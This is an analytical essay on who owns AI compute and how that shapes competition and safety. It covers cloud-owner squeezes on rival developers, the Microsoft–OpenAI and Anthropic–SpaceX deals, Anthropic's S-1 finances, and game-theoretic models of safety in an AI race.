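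A developer's place in the queue for compute can matter more than the price. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and one told reporters that renting them was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. A cloud company admitted internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. These startups may have been the least profitable customers in a shortage, but the effect on them was the same as deliberate exclusion.

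An owner can also decide who gets the newest chips. A tenant on old H100s gets much less compute from each megawatt than a lab that has moved to GB200s. Switching suppliers takes time, because software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. Changes to OpenAI's public code show it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. In 2024, Amazon and Google offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not change clouds without also changing chips. Some of Google's TPUs now go to outside buyers, which makes leaving a little easier.

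Quality of service is harder to observe. A rival's customers may get slower answers, more errors or lower usage limits, but ordinary congestion could cause any of these.

Finally, a cloud company can see much of what its tenants are doing. The FTC found that cloud partners received sensitive financial information, and that at least one could see its partner's sales and customer counts. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another company's documents mentioned the risk of cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research. An owner can benefit from this information without withholding chips or giving up compute sales, so this squeeze doesn't have to pass the test D × M > m. It is therefore the form of squeeze most likely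 to appear while demand for chips is high, and the one that a promise of supply does least to prevent.

### A model of squeezing without raising prices

Besanson's paper turns the question of service quality into a formal model. One company sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. A number of identical rivals build applications on the same model. The company sets an access price p, then chooses the quality of service q for itself and for its rivals. Users see an application's quality as

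Q = αq + (1 − α)e,

where e is the effort the application maker puts in and α is how much the underlying service matters. Users pick applications by quality and price, with some randomness (the standard "logit" model of demand). Better service attracts more rivals, and each pays the access price. Providing quality costs money, and each extra bit costs more than the last.

The company gives its own application better service than its rivals get if

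α × m × s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s] > pρη / q.

The left-hand side is what the company gains, both by improving its own service and by making its rivals' service worse. Here m is the margin on its own application, s₁ is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right-hand side is the access revenue it loses when rivals leave, where ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market and η is how strongly entry responds to quality. This is the same as the foreclosure condition, except that the company degrades service instead of withholding chips. Its incentive to do so rises with its margin on its own application and with the importance of the service, and falls when access is expensive or rivals can easily leave.

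Besanson then estimates the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the model implies for several companies in April 2026. Google gets 0.27, OpenAI 0.20, and Anthropic's consumer business 0.02, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access to others. Besanson presents these as a rough comparison of risk, not as measurements, but they don't follow from the formula. The gap is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With the 20 rivals Besanson assumes for Google, s₁ × [(1 − s₁) + s] is at most about 0.26, whatever the market shares are. Multiplying by Google's α of 0.8 and margin of 0.4 gives at most 0.084, less than a third of the reported gap. Subtracting the lost access revenue makes the result negative, so at Besanson's own values the model predicts no squeeze. The ranking seems to come mostly from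 a separate score for how integrated each company is, which isn't in the formula.

So the direction of each effect is more useful than the estimates. The economic model describes a model provider and application makers, so it has to be adapted to a compute owner and a frontier developer. In that case, α would be the importance of compute to the quality of an AI model, and η would depend on how easily the developer could rent compute elsewhere. Both were less favorable to developers in 2026 than in 2024, when compute was cheaper and easier to replace.

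Two extensions apply more directly. In the first, the company offers good service while rivals are deciding whether to build on it, then lets quality slip once switching is expensive. The cost of switching limits how far quality can fall. A five-year compute contract gives a developer some protection until it ends, but only if it specifies service quality and chip generation as well as quantity.

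The second concerns models that a company keeps from most of its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger at hacking, to only about a dozen partners. In Besanson's model, the gain from such a restriction grows with the difference between the two models and with the share of customers left out. A safety measure can therefore look much like foreclosure. Besanson proposes telling them apart by asking whether the company publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a legitimate need, and says what would have to happen before a wider release. Anthropic did all three, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

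### When integration hurts users

Integration can also go wrong without foreclosure, when a company ties itself to its own model and misses out on a better one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their setup, a company adapts one developer's model into an application, and a second developer later arrives with a competing model. Adapting a model costs less if its developer is open about how it works, and less still as the application company gains experience with it.

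When the first developer and the application company merge, the license fee between them disappears, removing a markup as in the chatbot example. The merged company adapts the model more thoroughly from the start. But Xu and colleagues assume that it then uses only its own model, even if the newcomer's would have been cheaper to adapt. They find that integration raises profits, user benefits and total welfare when experience with one model is valuable enough, but can reduce all three when experience matters little.

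With the paper's example parameters, integration doubles the application's quality in the first period, from 3.1 to 6.25. If first-period experience has no value, quality stays at 6.25 in the second period, whereas a separate company would have switched to the newcomer's model and reached 14.1. Users benefit overall only if that experience makes the merged company about twice as efficient at adapting its own model. These figures are specific to the example parameters, and the analysis leaves out differences in the AI models' basic capabilities, which matter a lot at the frontier.

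Xu and colleagues don't model compute, but a similar problem arises when a compute owner favors its own lab. Google would lose cloud revenue and users would lose choice if it reserved its chips for Gemini while Anthropic had the better coding model. In an extension of the paper, the merged company can use the rival's model for part of its business, which increases welfare compared with a complete lockout. Microsoft has moved in this direction despite its ties to OpenAI, adding Claude to its Copilot products from September 2025, according to Besanson.

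### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use, one of the five largest publicly known at the time. By October 2024 it had invested a total of $13.75 billion. Exclusivity protected Microsoft because OpenAI had to buy its compute from Microsoft, and businesses that wanted OpenAI's models on a large cloud had to use Microsoft's.

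The second of these is foreclosure of rival clouds, and it probably mattered more than any squeeze on OpenAI. Microsoft had little reason to hold OpenAI back, because it used OpenAI's models in its own products and received 20% of OpenAI's revenue. In the table above, that share makes withholding compute unprofitable even if every customer switches. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. In November 2023, during OpenAI's leadership crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

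A shortage of compute strained the arrangement. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity". That October, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. For a developer with an exclusive supplier, a shortage has much the same effect as a refusal to supply.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their deal in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new cloud business before going elsewhere. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March and a deal with Google in June, and Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October. But Microsoft was still the only company besides OpenAI allowed to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud. That conflicted with OpenAI's deal with Amazon, worth up to $50 billion, according to index.vn's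 *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*.

In April 2026 Microsoft gave up this exclusive right too (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). In return, it no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the other terms. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, and it will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that this share stays at 20%, but the total is now capped.

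Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, or after 2030, Microsoft will no longer lose 20 cents of every dollar that OpenAI fails to earn. A squeeze would then cost Microsoft much less, though it would still have its investment in OpenAI. By then Microsoft may also have stronger models of its own. OpenAI's protection is that it now has other suppliers, which it didn't in 2023.

### Barnett's defense of the partnerships

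Barnett thinks partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers help competition, and that competition agencies are wrong to think they harm it. In this account, cloud companies are good at raising money and building infrastructure, developers are good at research, and the partnerships let each do what it does best. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a working business. Venture capitalists might not have taken that risk, and a company without revenue couldn't have raised the money on the stock market. Microsoft's support may have let OpenAI overtake Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75% of the American chatbot market, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot and almost 6% for Gemini, so if Microsoft had meant to use OpenAI to dominate the market, it hadn't succeeded.

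Barnett adds that large technology companies have diversified their AI investments. Twelve of them made 648 investments in AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, counting each investor-company pair once. Most were in tools and applications, where no single company is likely to dominate. Critics of the partnerships should be able to describe a realistic alternative that would have brought independent developers to the frontier as quickly. Barnett warns that without such an alternative, blocking these deals might leave frontier models only to companies that can pay for them alone.

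That last point is hard to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest examples of developers that reached the frontier without large data centers of their own, and both used cloud companies' money and chips. The argument from non-exclusive contracts is weaker. Microsoft had some form of exclusive rights from 2019 to 2026, and these loosened after OpenAI had become valuable enough to bargain for it. A small developer without that bargaining power may not get the same terms. The number of investments is also a poor guide to compute, which a handful of companies control.

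At the American agency, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, concurred with part of the staff report and dissented from the rest. The law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

The documents the FTC collected also suggest that a division of labor may not last. One cloud company described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model became competitive. Executives at another had agreed that it made no sense to spend on both a partner and their own models, which gives a company good reason to supply its partner well. A company that sees the partnership as a bridge has that reason only until its own model is competitive, and the developer may then be renewing its contract with a direct competitor.

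Google already has a frontier model and chips that are in demand, and it competes with Anthropic for business customers. So far it has supplied Anthropic with more compute and backed the rent on data centers for it. SpaceX has leased Anthropic a whole data center. Both companies' decisions fit the foreclosure condition if they expect that most of the customers Anthropic lost would go to OpenAI.

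## Can a safety-focused developer stay at the frontier on rented compute?

Anthropic has more to lose from a squeeze than most developers. Its founders left OpenAI to build AI with more emphasis on safety, and it has reached the frontier while owning almost none of the chips it uses. It published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

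### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, about 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In 2025, it spent 160% of its revenue on compute, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

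In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, but its compute costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that each dollar of revenue took 58 cents of compute, up from 48 cents. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A developer that underestimates demand in a shortage can still get chips, but it pays extra for them.

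Long contracts avoid the surcharge, and Anthropic has signed many of them. Published estimates of what it has promised to spend range from $269 billion to $895 billion. Rijo (2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), Kahn (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) and Forlini all used the October prospectus but counted different contracts. The largest figure comes from the amended prospectus of November 2.

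| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $269.4 billion | Minimum spending on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Rijo |
| At least $475 billion | Those three, plus SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips | Kahn |
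| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | Rijo |

These measures overlap, so they can't be added together. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which is probably a mistake. Global Data Center Hub puts purchase commitments and unstarted leases at about $105 billion as of that date, so Anthropic must have signed most of the rest in 2026.

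About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, or on contracts that Anthropic or the supplier can end, which leaves roughly $682 billion firm. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Its revenue therefore has to keep growing to cover its compute.

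Its customers have promised much less. Most pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June 2026 they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn.

### Suppliers that also invest, resell and compete

Anthropic's largest cloud contract is with Google, to which it has committed at least $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier. Microsoft, a newer partner, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's cloud by 2033. Like Amazon and Google, Microsoft resells Claude, uses it and offers competing models.

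Anthropic warns its investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". Documents the FTC collected show cloud companies receiving that kind of information from AI developers they had invested in.

The cloud providers that invested in Anthropic hold non-voting shares, which give them little direct control. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general votes through a single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. A contract also caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026).

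But an investor can attach conditions to its money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's further funding depends on how much computing capacity is involved. If Anthropic slowed its sales out of caution, it could therefore lose funding as well as revenue. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to the targets because it blacked them out in the published contracts.

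### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies through a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. A partner finds a site, arranges the power, and builds and runs a data center for Anthropic alone. Anthropic signs a long lease on the space early and commits to the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a store chain signing a 20-year lease before the mall is built, which lets the developer borrow from a bank against the lease.

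Renting compute takes very little of Anthropic's own capital. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In one case, the investment firm Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own and pay for new American data centers, and Anthropic will pay rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks with a developer controlled by the investment company Apollo for as much as another gigawatt. The first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026.

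Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion of its chip rent from Broadcom by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% during a breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56.

Anthropic Direct limits some of the ways a compute owner can put pressure on Anthropic. In a dedicated building, a competitor can't move Anthropic to the back of the queue, slow its service or watch its usage. Anthropic can also choose between chip makers, since it already runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to divide work among them. The power contracts run for up to 20 years and the chip leases for about five, so Anthropic can refit the same site with the best chips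 available when the leases end.

Anthropic still has to buy chips, many of them Google's TPUs. Google can no longer reassign chips already in Anthropic's own building, but it could withhold the next generation. The long contracts also make costs harder to avoid. Some of the power agreements require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and to cover natural gas costs without a cap.

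The newer compute suppliers are also less financially secure than Google or Amazon. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if they can't borrow enough. The technology analyst Nick Patience notes that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing its facility. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't yet found.

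Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's buildout that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, found lenders increasingly fearful. Both could be right if lenders still trust Anthropic to pay but have stopped trusting the smaller companies that build for it.

### Renting from SpaceX

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had leased all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Elon Musk's xAI had built it to train Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models, but had since moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site. Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic for two years. Anthropic used the leased chips to raise usage limits for its coding tool and for customers of its Opus models.

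The price was $1.25 billion a month. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, the contract ran through May 2029 and covered about 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites. That works out to $5.27 per chip-hour, about double the $2 to $3 assumed earlier for an H100, although some of the chips may be faster than H100s.

The contract could end long before its stated end date, because either party could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. In late May, Musk described it as a 180-day lease (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). The two accounts probably agree, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but added that SpaceX might want the chips back if compute became very scarce.

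Musk has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Suppliers don't usually make compute conditional on the safety of a tenant's AI, and this condition would make the head of a competing lab the judge of that safety. After the initial period, he wouldn't need that right, because SpaceX can then end the agreement without giving a reason.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded the deal, and by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two versions in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

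| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, expected in December |
| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX, a competitor, could take that capacity away with three months' notice, starting in early April 2027, but Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

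### Why a rival chose to rent

SpaceX could have kept the chips and hoped that Anthropic's customers would move to Grok. The foreclosure condition from the previous section suggests why it didn't. With the same invented margins, and another tenant ready to take the chips, a squeeze is profitable only if the owner wins more than 20% of the customers its rival loses. By Besanson's figures, companies other than Anthropic hold 68% of the business market. If Anthropic's lost customers moved to those companies in proportion to their shares, SpaceX would need 13.6% of the market to win 20% of them. OpenAI and Google have 45%, which leaves 23% for everybody else, so SpaceX would need well over half of that.

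That seems unlikely for Grok. The 20% threshold also assumes that SpaceX would make a margin of 50 on each customer it gained, and it rises to 33% if the margin is 40. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, so its margin may well be below 40.

Renting out compute was profitable for SpaceX. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that this was SpaceX's first profitable quarter as a public company, and credits the AI business.

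SpaceX's reasons for renting to Anthropic in particular are weaker. It told the American securities regulator in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. So SpaceX would lose little whether it kept Anthropic as a customer or dropped it, and the 90-day clause lets it decide later. If Grok became good enough to win business customers, or if chips became scarcer, SpaceX might gain more by ending the agreements before the contract's final year.

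Anthropic seems to regard the lease as temporary. It says it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the Anthropic Direct sites open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's chips first, because they are expensive and the lease is easy to cancel. But some of the replacement capacity depends on suppliers that haven't yet secured financing, and SpaceX could give notice before that capacity is available.

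### Whether many suppliers make a strong customer

On a more favorable reading, suppliers compete for Anthropic's business at least as hard as Anthropic competes for chips. In the spring of 2026 it signed up for as much as five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to a funding announcement from GIC, an investor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reports talks in which Meta, another competitor, would lease it data center space. Anthropic also signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a seven-month-old cloud startup. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, compares this way of buying to hedging, in which a buyer spreads its risk so that no single failure is ruinous.

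Anthropic has avoided depending on one cloud provider the way OpenAI depended on Microsoft before 2025, when a compute shortage at Microsoft left OpenAI short too. Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each lose sales if it left. Anthropic can move work between four kinds of chips, so it could credibly threaten to leave. The non-voting shares and the cap on Google's stake also look like terms a company with alternatives can insist on.

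The evidence from Anthropic's customers is less encouraging. In a November 2026 survey cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude had run into rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances that slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, whose developer owns its data centers. Plan allowances are partly a pricing decision, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the shortage of chips. But Anthropic says demand for its products consistently exceeds its compute.

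Patience also points out that the hyperscalers own most of Anthropic's capacity, however many of them it uses, which gives them influence over its costs. Suppliers with no frontier model of their own, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, would give Anthropic the most independence, but they are having the most trouble borrowing. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%. Nvidia now says that its support for such companies will be selective and will start only once they have financing and working capacity. If several failed, Anthropic would have to turn back to its competitors to replace the lost capacity.

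Anthropic has a good deal of bargaining power over price and contract terms, but not enough to get all the compute it wants. That has been sufficient to keep it at the frontier, and its best model was two points behind OpenAI's in September 2026.

### What it costs to enter now

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Anthropic now spends that much in about four days.

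Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024, when costs were already rising. They wanted to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to keep short-term commercial pressure away from the work. By April 2025 SSI had raised about $3 billion. Google's parent company was among the investors, and Google also rented it TPUs, so SSI depended on a competitor much as Anthropic did. It had released no model by the end of 2025.

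In an interview that November, Sutskever argued that SSI was less outmatched than it looked because larger developers spend so much of their compute on serving customers. This is reasonable, and a developer with a better research idea needs less compute to test it. But $3 billion would have paid for nearly seven years of Anthropic's compute at its 2023 rate. At the late 2026 rate, it pays for four weeks, or eight weeks of research compute if research uses only half the total.

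Thinking Machines Lab is newer and less explicitly focused on safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July from investors including Nvidia. Its first product let customers adapt other companies' open-weight models, which brought in revenue without the cost of training a frontier model. In March 2026 it agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia invested again. Neither Thinking Machines nor SSI made any of the three highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026.

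Having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee success either. xAI built some of the world's largest data centers within a few years, but by May 2026 all 11 of its co-founders had left and it was renting out the data center it had built for Grok.

A developer that already knew which training run to do could rent enough chips for 10^26 operations for perhaps $140 million to $210 million. Staying near the frontier for a year, including running experiments and serving paying customers, costs Anthropic close to $40 billion. Raising that much requires revenue or an investor willing to wait a long time for a return, and Anthropic started when it needed neither on this scale. A new safety-focused developer taking the same path today would probably have to start in a much cheaper niche and grow from there, or persuade a compute owner to fund it.

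### How the bills bear on safety

Anthropic tells its investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it found a problem in a new model and held it back for two months, about $11.6 billion of compute payments would come due in that time, at next year's average rate. Anthropic could use the chips for research or for its older models, so it wouldn't lose all of that money. But it would still have to make the payments, and its competitors would carry on. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

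Smaller decisions carry the same kind of cost. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The policy covers many things besides catastrophic misuse, but any developer that enforces such rules strictly has to replace the lost revenue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. The November amendment makes this more pressing, because Anthropic now warns that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety framework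 defines as AI dramatically speeding up progress. That would trigger stricter safety rules just as the larger compute bills start to arrive.

Anthropic hasn't always put revenue first. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from most of its customers, even though it had willing buyers and reasons to sell. It also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. On June 10, the day a group of financiers announced that it was raising about $35 billion for Anthropic's chips, Amodei renewed a call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Anthropic can consistently want a rule that binds everyone while buying the compute to compete without one, but this means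 it buys the compute whether or not governments adopt the rule.

Anthropic's unusual governance protects it from only some of this pressure. The founders' votes and the trust allow the board to give up profit for safety even when ordinary shareholders would object. But Anthropic still has to pay its landlords, chip lessors and lenders regardless of its mission, and they could take back the data centers if it missed enough payments.

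For now, Anthropic has enough money to be careful if it chooses. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of compute payments at next year's rate without selling anything. Its November share sale raised about $81 billion more, though part of that may have gone to existing shareholders. The pressure will grow later, because more than $800 billion of the commitments fall due after September 2027. By then, Anthropic will need either much higher revenue or investors still willing to lend.

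## Does concentrated compute ownership make the AI race more careful or less?

How cautious a developer can be also depends on how close its rivals are. Holding a model back for two months is easier when the nearest competitor is a year behind than when it is two weeks behind, and compute helps determine the size of that lead. Researchers have built formal models of this problem since 2013. In most of them, close rivals are dangerous, but the models differ on whether giving one developer more compute would help.

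### A leader is only as careful as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

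A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. That gamble is worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, so it takes the gamble and overtakes. If the leader picks 0.8, the runner-up has to go below 0.4 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.4, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the runner-up stays behind.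 The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.8. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 95% |

In this model, the runner-up never wins, but it makes the race dangerous just by being close enough to win if it gave up more of its precautions.

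Armstrong and colleagues then drew the capabilities at random, between zero and some maximum. The maximum determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
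| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has no particular reason to gamble. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

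The result about information is probably the least reliable of these. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch and respond to each other over time. They find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

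### What cheaper compute does to safety

In Armstrong's model, capability comes from nowhere. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy it in the form of compute. Each developer pays a price r per unit and divides what it buys between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable, which some researchers call the safety tax. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of not causing one.

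A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. Winning is worth 1 if nobody has caused a disaster. If somebody has, every developer pays a cost d. With σ as the probability of no disaster, each developer tries to maximize

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p).

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their model with algebra, so they searched for equilibria by computer and checked each claim at many combinations of parameter values. They call these claims robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs.

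If compute gets more expensive, identical developers buy less of it for both purposes. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every developer halves both kinds of spending. The odds of safety are then multiplied by (1/2)^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the factor is 1.19, and a 20% chance of disaster falls to 17%. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 0.84, and the chance rises to 23%. Expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the safety problem grows faster than the ability to solve it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but making a chatbot harmless is easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers.

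The price of compute can also differ between developers. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, a moderate discount reduced safety. With a very large discount, the chance of a disaster fell toward zero, because the rival could hardly compete and the favored developer could spend its cheap compute on precautions. This second result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better system is worth more, or if the developer wants it sooner, even an unchallenged leader has a reason to keep spending on performance.

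An integrated company's lab resembles the favored developer, because it gets compute at cost while tenants also pay the supplier's margin. Jensen and colleagues mention Microsoft's deal with OpenAI as an example of a cloud company giving one developer better terms. Neither arrangement makes compute nearly free, and Google still pays for its chips and electricity. The discount from ownership is probably moderate, and in the model a moderate discount may well make things worse.

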